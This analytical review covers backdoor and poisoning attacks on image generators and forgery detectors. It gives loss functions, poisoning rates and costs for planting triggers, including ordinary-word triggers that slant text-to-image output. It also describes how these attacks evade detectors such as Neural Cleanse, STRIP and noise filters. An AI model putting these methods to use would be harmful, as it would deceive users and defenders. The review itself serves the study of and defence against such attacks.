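*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) found that plain data poisoning works badly on a GAN. If a tenth of the training pictures are stop signs, the generator should produce stop signs about a tenth of the time, because nothing in the data ties them to a particular input code. In a forgery detector, the false label provides that tie. Target pictures had to make up at least 10% of the training data before the GAN produced them reasonably well, and at that share the attack was easy to notice and training was unstable.

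They therefore changed the training objective and started from a finished generator $G$. The altered generator $G^*$ learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_z\lVert G^*(z)-G(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert G^*(z_{\text{trigger}})-x_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term keeps the generator's pictures close to the original ones on ordinary codes. The second makes one code, $z_{\text{trigger}}$, produce the attacker's picture $x_{\text{target}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. This method made a StyleGAN face generator output a stop sign for that code. It took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41 days to train StyleGAN from scratch, and changed the pixels of ordinary faces by just over 2% on average.

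In this attack, the trigger was a single random latent code, which nobody would enter by chance. Rawat and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish the model with example code that sets the random-number generator to a known state, so that the victim draws the trigger without knowing it. They also argue that the attack can do damage even if nobody triggers it, because a company that learned its model could produce illegal pictures would probably have to withdraw it.

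### Glasses drawn on noise

A diffusion model starts from a whole image of noise, which leaves room for a trigger that looks like something. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, used this to shift the distribution of the noise. A clean training image fades into noise centred on zero. In their attack, a poisoned example after $t$ steps is

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\bigl(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\bigr)\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

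where $y$ is the attacker's target picture and $r$ is a training photograph with the trigger pasted over it. Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to one and $x'_t$ is almost the target. When $\bar\alpha_t$ has fallen to 0.25, the example is half $y$ and half $r$, plus noise of strength 0.87. By the end, $y$ has gone and only noise centred on $r$ remains. A network that learns to run these steps backwards will start from noise with the trigger in it and arrive at $y$. Clean examples follow the usual formula, so noise without the trigger still turns into ordinary faces.

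Chou and colleagues planted a backdoor in a public generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces. The trigger was a drawing of a pair of eyeglasses, and the target was a picture of a cat. A poisoning rate of 20% was enough to make the generator produce that picture every time the glasses were added to its input noise. Even at 50%, the generator's ordinary faces had an FID about 10% better than the original's.

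The glasses are a natural trigger only in a weak sense, although Chou and colleagues call them realistic and meaningful for face images. The attacker adds a fixed drawing of glasses to the starting noise, in the same position each time, and nobody in a photograph wears them. The drawing works much like the grey box that the same paper uses on CIFAR-10. The backdoor also worked when the model had to repair a damaged picture that contained the trigger. A real pair of glasses in such a picture might come close to the drawing, but nobody seems to have tested this.

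The attack also requires far more control than adding pictures to a dataset, because the attacker changes the loss function as well as the data. The attacker therefore has to train or fine-tune the model and hand it to the victim.

### Why the sampler matters

A sampler is the procedure that runs the denoising steps. The original one adds a little fresh noise at each step, while many newer ones add none and need fewer steps. The eyeglasses attack does poorly with the newer kind, and Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, explain why. On a poisoned example, the network has to predict

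$$\epsilon-\frac{2H(t)}{(1+\zeta)\,G^2(t)}\,r,$$

where $H$ and $G$ here depend only on the step and the noise schedule. The number $\zeta$ is one for a sampler that adds fresh noise and zero for one that doesn't. The correction for $r$ therefore has to be twice as large for the newer samplers, and a network trained for the original sampler supplies only half of it. The attacker has to fix $\zeta$ during training, which means guessing what kind of sampler the victim will use.

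With the right correction, poisoning about 10% of CIFAR-10 was enough for all nine sampler settings that Chou and colleagues tried. On CelebA-HQ the attack again needed 20%, and it made the FID of ordinary faces 25% to 85% worse. They expect longer training to reduce this gap. Until it does, a user who compares the downloaded model's FID with the published figure has good reason to suspect the model.

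The sampler also affects how well the defence works. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* reports a defence discovered by accident, in which the sampler clips the model's current estimate of the finished picture to the valid range of pixel values at each step. With the original sampler, clipping disabled the backdoor and left ordinary pictures about as good as before. A year later, the same researchers tried clipping with the newer samplers. With most of them, it spoiled the ordinary pictures and the backdoor survived.

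### The style of an input picture

Image-to-image generators rework a picture that the user supplies, so the trigger can be part of a real scene. In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the picture's style as the trigger. They used another model to redraw ordinary photographs in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, then trained three diffusion models to turn any picture in that style into one fixed image.

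Simply pairing the redrawn pictures with the target didn't work and made the models worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed what the network predicts on a poisoned example, from the noise $\epsilon$ to

$$x_t-i,$$

where $i$ is the target picture in compressed form. The sampler subtracts whatever the network predicts, and taking $x_t-i$ away from $x_t$ leaves $i$, apart from some scaling. They did this only for the last denoising steps. At earlier steps $x_t$ is mostly noise, and the network learned to treat noise itself as the trigger, so that it produced the target for every input.

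At a poisoning rate of 5%, the style backdoors had an attack success rate of 61.5%, while earlier attacks with added triggers reached 90% or more. Elijah and TERD, two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger, detected 98% to 100% of the earlier attacks but none of the style backdoors. Evading these defences is less impressive than it looks, because a style has no fixed pattern for them to reconstruct.

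The backdoor also fires when a user requests the same style in a text prompt. Because the generator draws the style itself in this case, this is some evidence that it learned the style and not merely the traces left by the model that redrew the photographs. It also means that many innocent users would set off the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues used general photographs, so it is unknown whether a subtler style, such as evening light on a portrait, would work as well.

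### Ordinary words that change a face

Attackers can also put the trigger in the prompt. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned celebrity faces so that adding a certain word to the caption produced a fixed target picture. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked well. Words that barely changed the caption's encoding worked poorly, because the model couldn't distinguish captions with the trigger from those without it and tended to produce the target for both. Common words might therefore seem to be poor triggers.

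Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, got around this by using two ordinary words together as the trigger and by aiming for a much smaller change. Their attack alters only features that the prompt leaves open. For example, if a user asks for a president writing a letter without mentioning hair or clothes, the attacker wants the model to draw a bald man in a red tie.

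Naseh and colleagues created their poisoned data by having a language model write short prompts containing both "president" and "writing". They had the commercial generator Midjourney draw each scene with a bald president in a red tie, then paired the picture with the original prompt, which describes the scene accurately but mentions neither the baldness nor the tie. About 80% of the pictures passed a standard filter that discards images whose captions don't fit. The method resembles a clean-label attack, except that the attacker supplies new images instead of altering existing ones.

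They fine-tuned the model on 400 of these pictures and 400 clean ones for each trigger word on its own. The clean pictures train the model not to respond to either word alone, much as the correctly labelled fakes in the smile attack train a detector to respond only to the smile. They then generated 6,000 images from 300 varied prompts that contained both words. A bald president in a red tie appeared in 64.6% of them, compared with 12.0% for the clean model. When the prompt contained only one of the words, the average rate rose from 4.4% for the clean model to 9.8%, and with neither word it stayed at zero. The fine-tuned model's images matched their prompts as well as the clean model's did.

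Naseh and colleagues describe the increase as four- to eightfold, which is roughly right for five of their six examples.

| Words in the prompt | Planted feature | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0 | 64.6 | 5.4 times |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 43.9 | 68.8 | 1.6 times |
| professor, cinematic | Female | 8.6 | 68.5 | 8.0 times |
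| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5 | 50.2 | 3.7 times |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2 | 80.8 | 4.4 times |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9 | 47.4 | 6.9 times |

The exception is the prompt about a Chinese person eating. The clean model already drew an old person 43.9% of the time for this prompt, so the rate couldn't have risen by more than a factor of 2.3.

A vision-language model counted these features. Its labels matched people's on 97.6% of a sample for skin colour and 90.4% for the top hat, which is accurate enough for differences of this size.

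The backdoor sometimes activates when a prompt contains only one of its two trigger words. In the professor example, such prompts produced the planted feature 48.8% of the time on average, up from 15.3% in the clean model. Users who never typed both words would therefore still see much of the bias.

The poisoned data cost only $12.80 to $17.80 to make, counting about 500 Midjourney pictures at two to three cents each and $2.80 for the language model. This excludes fine-tuning, which the attacker doesn't have to pay for if somebody else trains on the poisoned pictures. Naseh and colleagues tested that case by mixing their 400 pictures into datasets of up to 200,000, the largest of which was 0.2% poisoned. The bias stayed well above the clean model's. Further training on as many as 50,000 clean pictures reduced the bias but did not remove it. They did not test training from scratch, for which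 developers use far larger datasets.

### The meaning of a prompt in any wording

A defender can look for trigger words by testing them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made this harder by using the meaning of a prompt as the trigger. In their main example, the trigger is any prompt that describes a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, regardless of wording.

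The attack needs no poisoned images, but the attacker has to edit the model's weights. In Stable Diffusion, the developing picture takes in information from the prompt through cross-attention layers, and each of these layers first multiplies the encoded prompt by two matrices. If $W$ is one of the original matrices and $W'$ the edited version, the attack minimises, up to weighting,

$$\sum_i\lVert W'c_i-Wc_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert W's_j-Ws_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

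The $c_i$ are encodings of 11 wordings of the trigger, and $c_{\text{target}}$ encodes the prompt the attacker wants the model to follow instead. The first term makes the model respond to each wording as if the user had typed the attacker's prompt. The $s_j$ encode fragments with only part of the trigger's meaning, such as the cat without the butterfly, and the second term makes the model treat them as it did before. Wordings outside these 11 also activate the backdoor because prompts with similar meanings have similar encodings, and multiplying similar encodings by the same matrix gives similar results.

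All 100 new wordings that Chen and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 triggered the backdoor. Adding the second term reduced the rate at which fragments also triggered it from 77.8% to 3.0%. Whole sentences that left out one element were a bigger problem. On the larger model SDXL, 37.8% of prompts without the subject and 30.0% of those without the scene still triggered the backdoor.

Four detection tests flagged between 2.0% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts. The same tests flagged 5.4% to 18.7% of prompts on a clean model, so their detection rates were little better than their false alarm rates. The attack evades these tests largely because its output contains several objects. When Chen and colleagues used a target with a single object, two of the tests caught 98% and 100% of the triggered prompts. Those two tests detect unusually uniform patterns in the cross-attention layers, which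 a single target object produces however the trigger is worded.

Their examples don't involve faces, but the method could presumably also use the meaning of a prompt about a politician or a doctor as a trigger. The features that Naseh and colleagues planted would be suitable targets.

### Fixed pictures and slanted faces

Someone who asks for a face and gets a cat knows at once that something is wrong. A backdoor that outputs a fixed picture is therefore useful mostly for embarrassing a company or for a single use at a chosen moment, and the attacker has to make sure that nobody triggers it early. A trigger value of −100 in the latent code prevents this much better than a common style, which ordinary users could produce by accident.

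When a backdoor produces a biased face, accidental activation isn't a problem for the attacker. The attack that uses "president" and "writing" as triggers depends on strangers typing these ordinary words, receiving a plausible picture that fits their prompt, and sharing it. Naseh and colleagues advise against a bias rate close to 100%, because users might then notice the bias.

A single picture can't reveal such a backdoor, because the clean model also drew a bald president in a red tie 12% of the time. Twenty pictures from the right prompts would usually be enough, since about thirteen from the backdoored model should have the planted features, compared with two or three from the clean one. But a defender would have to know which prompts to try and which features to count. Pairing 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs gives a million combinations, or 20 million pictures at twenty each. If a trigger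 leaks as badly as the one for the professor, a defender could try the words one at a time and would need far fewer pictures.

Salem and colleagues' generator, an early example of slanted output, produces only women's faces when triggered. But its trigger is so artificial that only someone who controls the latent code could use it. So far, experiments have combined slanted faces with natural triggers only in text-to-image models.

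### Face swapping and reenactment

Very little research covers backdoors in the generators that face forgers use most directly, such as models that swap faces, transfer expressions between people (reenactment), or produce new pictures of a given person. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment with a natural trigger in any of these models. The closest work that Chen and colleagues cite covers image-editing models and user-customised text-to-image models.

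In an older experiment, Salem and colleagues also backdoored an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. They trained it on CelebA. When a face had a coloured square in the corner, the network returned the negative of the picture. It reconstructed other faces almost as accurately as a clean network did. The trigger was an ordinary patch, but the experiment is relevant because many face-swapping programs use autoencoders.

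A smile would probably work as a trigger too. A reenactment model has to recognise a smile to transfer it, so the network already contains the information a backdoor would need. The backdoor could give the output face a slightly wrong identity or add a visible flaw that reveals the forgery. This is only an inference from how these models work, and the backdoor could fail if, for example, the network blends the change into every expression instead of limiting it to broad smiles.

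### Looking for backdoors in generators

The simplest check is to generate many pictures and look for odd ones. Rawat and colleagues show that this can miss a trigger in the latent code. Even if every code whose 128 numbers are all positive activated the backdoor, a random code would do so with a probability of only $2^{-128}$. In experiments with small generators of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 objects, they drew a million pictures from each. For most of the attacks, none of these pictures was closer to the target than the best match from a clean generator.

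Searching for a code that reproduces a suspected target worked much better, but the defender has to guess the target first. The search also failed on both GANs when the attacker had added new units to the network and left the old ones unchanged. The StyleGAN attack is of this type, and Rawat and colleagues thought such a search was probably the only way to find it. A defender can also try to remove the trigger's effect by continuing to train the generator to reproduce its own ordinary pictures.

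*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check text-to-image models for backdoors using only prompts and finished pictures. One model lists the objects in the prompt and another lists those in the picture. Any object that appears in only one list is suspicious. The method then removes some of the matching objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and checks whether the discrepancy is still there. A tree that the generator added by chance will usually disappear, but an object added by the backdoor should remain.

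Li and colleagues tested this method on eight versions of earlier attacks, with the trigger in half of the prompts. They compared it with UFID, an older method that alters the prompt slightly and raises an alarm if the resulting pictures are too similar. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered prompts that a method catches.

| Method | F1, average of all attacks (%) | False alarms, average of all attacks (%) | F1, fixed picture only (%) |
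|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | 89.5 | 15.1 | 80.0 |
| UFID | 72.3 | 48.8 | 90.9 |

The older method is better at catching fixed pictures, which fits with how conspicuous they are, while BlackMirror is better when only part of the picture changes. Without its second step, BlackMirror raised false alarms on 93.1% of ordinary prompts.

A false-alarm rate of 15.1% is still high for everyday use. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, the method would raise about 150 false alarms for each correct alarm. The method is more useful for flagging prompts for review than for blocking them.

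Li and colleagues did not test planted bias, and their method seems poorly suited to it. It treats objects that appear in both the prompt and the picture as unrelated to the trigger. In Naseh and colleagues' attack, the president appears in both and is half of the trigger, so deleting him could turn off the backdoor during the check. The default threshold also requires the discrepancy to appear in practically every new picture. If each picture has a 64.6% chance of showing the planted features, all five new pictures will show them only about 11% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more planted bias, but it would also flag more of the patterns that clean models produce, such as presidents in suits.

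Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look at the denoising steps instead of the picture. If $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise that the model predicts at step $t$, they compute

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}),$$

the mean squared difference between the predictions at neighbouring steps. For ordinary prompts this changes smoothly. In the attacks they examined, it jumped at certain steps when the prompt contained a trigger, apparently because the backdoor was pulling the picture away from its normal course. The service that runs the model can then fine-tune it at just those steps to remove the backdoor.

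Across five attacks, this raised average detection accuracy by 11% over existing methods, and the repair disabled 98.5% of the triggered samples while slightly reducing picture quality. An auditor can work without the model's weights but needs 500 clean samples and a log of the predicted noise, both of which come from the service under audit. Wang and colleagues assume that the service downloaded a backdoored model unknowingly, but a service that had planted the backdoor itself could supply false logs.

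Planted bias may be hard to detect with this method too. Turning a dog into a zebra takes the picture far from its normal course, but the clean model sometimes draws a bald president in a red tie anyway. The jump between steps could therefore be much smaller for planted bias, or too small to separate from ordinary variation.

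## Why common defences miss natural triggers

There are more tools for finding backdoors in forgery detectors than in generators, but most of the standard ones date from 2018 and 2019, when the typical trigger was a small patch in a fixed place. Each defence relies on some property of such patches that a smile may lack. Han and colleagues tested four of these defences on their smile and rough-skin triggers and report that the triggers got past all four, though some of these results are much stronger than others.

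### Searching for the smallest patch

When a backdoor's trigger is a white square, adding the square to any image moves that image into the attacker's class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect to test for backdoors. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest patch that moves nearly every image into that class, and suspects a backdoor if one class needs a far smaller patch than the others. The test requires the trained model and some clean images, but not the poisoned data.

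The search has two unknowns. The pattern $\Delta$ is a picture, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly each pixel of that picture covers the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

and for each class $y_t$ the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\bigl(f(x'),\,y_t\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ puts the altered images in class $y_t$. The second penalises large masks, and the search adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of the images still change class. If $s_i$ is the size of the mask for class $i$, its anomaly index is

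$$A_i=\frac{\lvert s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_j\lvert s_j-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert}.$$

An unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The trigger in four of the six was a white square covering about 1% of the image. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because it didn't occur naturally in any of the images.

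The same mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ have to work on every image. This suits a square trigger better than a smile, because a mouth painted in one place would fit some faces and land on the chin of others. Detectors crop their pictures to the face, so a painted mouth might roughly fit many of them, but it would have to be large and fairly opaque to hide the mouth already there. Rough skin would need an even larger mask because it covers the whole face.

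A trigger can evade the test simply by being large. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on road signs, the index dropped below the threshold once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. They could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture in a face recognition model with 1,283 people, but only up to 18% in a model that recognises ten handwritten digits. They explain that with more classes, a larger patch is needed to force every image into a class without a backdoor, so a larger trigger still stands out. This would make large triggers especially hard to detect in a forgery detector, which has only two classes.

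It also has too few classes for the outlier test to work at all. Call the two mask sizes $a$ and $b$, with $a<b$. Their median is $(a+b)/2$, and both differ from it by $(b-a)/2$, which is therefore the median difference too. Both classes get the same index,

$$A=\frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826\,(b-a)/2}\approx 0.67,$$

even if one mask is a thousand times smaller than the other. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the index with a ratio,

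$$R=\frac{\lVert m_{\text{real}}\rVert_1}{\lVert m_{\text{fake}}\rVert_1}.$$

A low $R$ means that an unusually small patch is enough to make images pass as real. The natural triggers had a higher $R$ than most of the added triggers, so they were harder to detect this way. The slight warp also had a high $R$, which Han and colleagues attribute to that attack's noise mode, in which the attacker adds randomly warped images with correct labels.

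Defenders can use the ratio $R$ to rank attacks, but they need a threshold to decide when a detector is suspicious. There is no reason to expect $R=1$ from a clean detector, since making a fake look real may be harder than making a photograph look fake. Han and colleagues propose no threshold, so a defender would have to train several clean detectors on similar data and measure how much their ratios vary.

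A search can correctly detect a backdoor but recover a different trigger from the one the attacker used. Wang and colleagues used the recovered patch to identify the neurons behind a backdoor and switch them off. In one face recognition model, whose trigger was a square covering 7% of the image, this cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to ignore the recovered patch instead cut the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. A defender who recovered a dark blob over the mouth when the real trigger was a smile could likewise block the blob but not the smile, and would have no original trigger to test the repair against.

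### Blending the input with other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, inspect each picture as it arrives instead of inspecting the model. They make $N$ copies of it, blend each copy with a different clean picture and run the model on the results. If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, the picture's entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}.$$

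Blending obscures the content of an ordinary picture, so the model's predictions are uncertain and their entropy $H$ is high. A white square stays visible in every blend, so the model still predicts the attacker's class with high confidence and $H$ is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues explain the method in terms of predictions that vary from blend to blend, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend on its own. A model that confidently chose a different class for each blend would also have an entropy of zero.

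The defender sets STRIP's threshold using only clean pictures. When the threshold rejected 1% of clean pictures, STRIP caught every triggered picture in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth. It also separated triggered from clean pictures without error when Gao and colleagues used a large trigger, a cartoon blended over the whole image at 30% strength.

STRIP can therefore work on large triggers, as long as they survive blending. A cartoon is still recognisable at half its usual strength. But when a smile is blended at half strength with someone else's closed mouth, both mouths are visible and the network may no longer detect the smile. In that case, blending has damaged the trigger along with the rest of the face.

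Han and colleagues computed the entropy of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned faces for each attack, and their results fit this explanation. With natural triggers, the two groups overlapped heavily, and the poisoned faces sometimes had the higher entropy. With added triggers, the poisoned faces generally had lower entropy, most clearly for the blended cartoon and the pale stripes. This is good evidence that the attacks differ, but comparing the distributions doesn't show how many poisoned faces STRIP would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

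It is also unclear how well STRIP suits forgery detectors, since it was tested on models with 10 or 43 classes. A blend of two faces doesn't look like a photograph of anyone, so a detector might confidently classify every blend as fake. Clean pictures would then have low entropy too.

### Removing neurons that clean images leave idle

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, try to repair the model instead. They observe that a network backdoored with a patch trigger often has neurons that are almost inactive on clean images but activate when the patch appears. The defender therefore runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activity and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.

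Fine-pruning first removes neurons that neither clean inputs nor the trigger activates, so accuracy and the attack success rate don't change. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate falls sharply. When the defender starts removing neurons that the model uses for clean inputs, accuracy drops and the pruning stops. A short round of fine-tuning on clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy.

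One of the original tests used a face recognition model covering 1,283 people, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. Pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to zero and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. But Liu and colleagues pasted the same picture of one pair onto every face, which makes the trigger much more like a sticker than like the variety of sunglasses people wear. The result therefore doesn't show that pruning removes natural triggers in general.

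A smile is harder to isolate. Many clean faces smile, so the neurons that respond to smiles are active on clean images and are deleted late. Removing them would probably reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can create this problem deliberately by forcing the backdoor to use the same neurons as the ordinary task. A smile trigger may produce the same overlap without the attacker having to force it.

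Han and colleagues report that the ASR of their triggers stayed high after pruning. This is weaker evidence than the STRIP result. They don't report the same test for the white square, so it isn't clear that the square would have done worse on the same detector. They also describe only pruning, not the further training on clean data that Liu and colleagues added to deal with shared neurons.

Further training on clean images might work better against a smile trigger than against a patch. Wang and colleagues found that such retraining alone left white-square backdoors with an ASR above 93%, presumably because no clean image has a white square, so nothing in the data contradicts the backdoor. Clean data for a forgery detector does contain some smiling fakes correctly labelled "fake", and each one contradicts the backdoor a little. An attacker who chooses a very rare kind of smile leaves the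 defender with few such examples, and nobody has measured how many are needed to remove the backdoor.

### Rotating, compressing and cropping

The easiest defence is to alter every picture before it reaches the model. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that patch backdoors often stop working if the patch's position or appearance changes between training and testing. A defender who doesn't know where the patch is can flip or shrink the whole picture. According to *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), this suits people who use somebody else's model through an online service, because it needs no extra data and no access to the model itself.

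In the StyleGAN experiments, a ten-degree rotation disabled most of the white squares and weakened the slight warp, but the natural triggers kept an ASR above 98%. The ASR of the rough-skin trigger even rose slightly, but part of that rise probably came from the detector becoming more likely to accept this attacker's faces in general. After the rotation, it accepted 5.0% of the attacker's faces that had no trigger, up from 0.8%.

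Han and colleagues ran a wider set of tests with Stable Diffusion. They rotated the images by 15 degrees, compressed them as JPEG files, cropped them to the central 250 by 250 pixels, or shrank them to 90% of their size and enlarged them again. The table shows the ASR for each change.

| Change to the test image | White square (%) | Slight warp (%) | Smile (%) | Smile and youth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
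| None | 100.0 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Rotation | 3.4 | 19.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| JPEG compression | 100.0 | 83.8 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Central crop | 0.0 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 100.0 | 45.3 | 95.7 | 96.3 |

The white square is more robust than its reputation suggests. Compression and shrinking had no effect on it, and rotation and cropping defeated it mainly because it sat in the corner. A forger could move it towards the middle of the face, where it would stay in the picture but be more conspicuous. The warp did not survive shrinking but did survive cropping, perhaps because the detector's training already included random crops that kept between 70% and 100% of each image.

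None of the four changes affects facial expressions, and only the natural triggers still worked after all four, with a loss of at most five percentage points. This is the best-supported claim in their favour.

Rotation did not stop the smile trigger, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from at least 99.8% to between 94.5% and 99.0%, depending on which attack the detector had been exposed to. At those rates, a website that checked a million ordinary pictures a day would get at least 10,000 of them wrong.

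### Sorting the training data by features

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Two methods from 2018 do this using the features that a network computes just before it assigns a class.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that a network puts clean and poisoned images in the same class for different reasons. For example, it recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but it labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the Post-it on it. They take all the images with one label, compress the network's features for them to a few dimensions and divide them into two clusters. In a clean class, the clusters tend to be about equal in size and not very distinct. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned images ended up in a cluster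 of their own. The triggers were a few inverted pixels in the corner of a digit, a Post-it on a stop sign and, in text, a signature at the end of a film review.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction $v$ in which the features of a class vary most. If $R(x_i)$ is the feature list of image $i$ and $\bar R$ the average for the class, the image's outlier score is

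$$\tau_i=\bigl((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2 .$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains again. Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the clean and poisoned images are far enough apart. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be their average features, $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class. It is enough that

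$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the main smile experiment, poisoned faces made up between 5% and 6% of the images labelled "real". With $\varepsilon = 0.055$, the averages would have to be about $\sqrt{6/0.055}\approx 10.4$ times $\sigma$ apart. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so a smaller gap may be enough in practice. Their method removed most or all of the poisoned images from CIFAR-10, where the triggers were single pixels and small shapes.

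Either method can fail when the poisoned images have the same features as the clean images around them. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the attacker alters correctly labelled images so that their features match those of images with the trigger. Spectral signatures had to find 100 of these altered images among 800 and was allowed to flag 135. It found none for most pairs of classes, and nearly half for only one pair. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions similar trouble with a related clustering method when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed triggers of this kind, so the faintness of a trigger evidently doesn't reliably predict how well its features separate from those of clean images.

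Tao and colleagues tried activation clustering on natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses in models trained on clean data. The method could not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious. This result may not apply to a smile planted as a trigger, because their models were not trained on poisoned examples.

Han and colleagues tested neither method, which leaves a large gap because there are good arguments on both sides. The poisoned faces could blend in with the many smiling photographs in the "real" class. That class also came in equal parts from two collections, FFHQ and CelebA, so a search for two clusters might separate the collections instead of isolating the poisoned faces. In the defence's favour, Chen and colleagues say that their method works on classes made up of several groups.

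It helps the defender that every poisoned face in the "real" class is a fake. The detector still has to reject fakes that don't smile, so it has learned to recognise StyleGAN's traces almost perfectly. It accepts a photograph because the traces are absent, and a poisoned face because a broad smile appears alongside them. Chen and colleagues exploit this difference. They also suggest removing a suspicious cluster, training a new model without it and using that model to classify the removed images. A forgery detector trained without the poison would presumably classify the poisoned faces as fake, revealing that their labels are wrong.

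Abbasi and colleagues note that poison with false labels is often the easiest kind for these methods to find, and the smile attack relies on false labels. In Sarkar and colleagues' face recognition tests, clustering caught most of the smile-filter images. Until somebody runs the test on a forgery detector, the claim that natural triggers evade common defences doesn't extend to this group.

### What 22 people noticed

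The last defence is a person who looks through the data. In Han and colleagues' study of 22 people, each percentage probably comes from 44 judgements, two per person. The results for all the attacks are below, in whole numbers.

| Images | Flagged, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1 |
| Slight warp | 3 |
| Smile and youth | 4 |
| Rough skin | 5 |
| Smile | 6 |
| White square | 27 |
| Pale stripes | 34 |
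| Hidden pattern fitted to each image | 39 |
| Blended cartoon | 44 |

If people were equally likely to flag the smile and the white square, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 studies.

The smile had six images flagged and the warp had three, but a gap at least this large would occur in about 48% of studies even if there were no real difference. Han and colleagues respond to the warp's lower count by noting that its ASR is slightly lower than that of the smile with youth, and so concede that the warp is no easier to see.

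Even the comparison with clean images is largely inconclusive. A split of six against one would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and four against one about 36%. These calculations treat the 44 judgements as independent, although each person made two. The natural triggers may be slightly more noticeable than clean images, as in the raw numbers, or no more noticeable at all. A cheap study with a few hundred judgements per attack would settle the question.

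Someone curating a dataset would also see the labels, which the participants apparently did not. All the smiling faces were generated but labelled "real", so a curator who is good at spotting generated faces could reject them without noticing anything odd about the smile.

A defender can also check which part of a picture the detector relied on. When the trigger was a white square, Grad-CAM highlighted the bottom right corner, which a forgery detector should have no reason to rely on. When the trigger was a smile, it highlighted the mouth, which would not seem suspicious.

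### A backdoor trained to be unstable

In *FIDA* (August 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues tested facial attributes as triggers against newer defences. They attacked a face encoder, a network that turns a face into a list of features that other people use to build their own classifiers. Their triggers were thickened eyebrows, red lips, glasses and a beard, which software draws to fit each face. The attacker retrains a clean encoder and passes it on, which requires much more control than adding pictures to a dataset.

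Several defences for encoders, like STRIP, look for images whose features stay stable when the defender adds noise. Triggered images tend to have stable features because the attacker has trained the network to give them all nearly the same ones. Chen and colleagues added a training term that rewards large changes in a triggered image's features under noise. They tested the backdoor with and without this term against SymND, a noise-based filter designed for face encoders.

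| Task | ASR without the extra term (%) | After the filter (%) | ASR with the extra term (%) | After the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 99.65 | 1.20 | 99.82 | 99.82 |
| Emotion | 97.84 | 1.30 | 99.10 | 99.10 |
| Age | 99.82 | 2.80 | 99.87 | 99.87 |

The columns without the extra term matter most for natural triggers. The eyebrows were the same in both versions, and without the special training the filter stopped nearly all of them, so looking like part of the face did not protect the trigger here.

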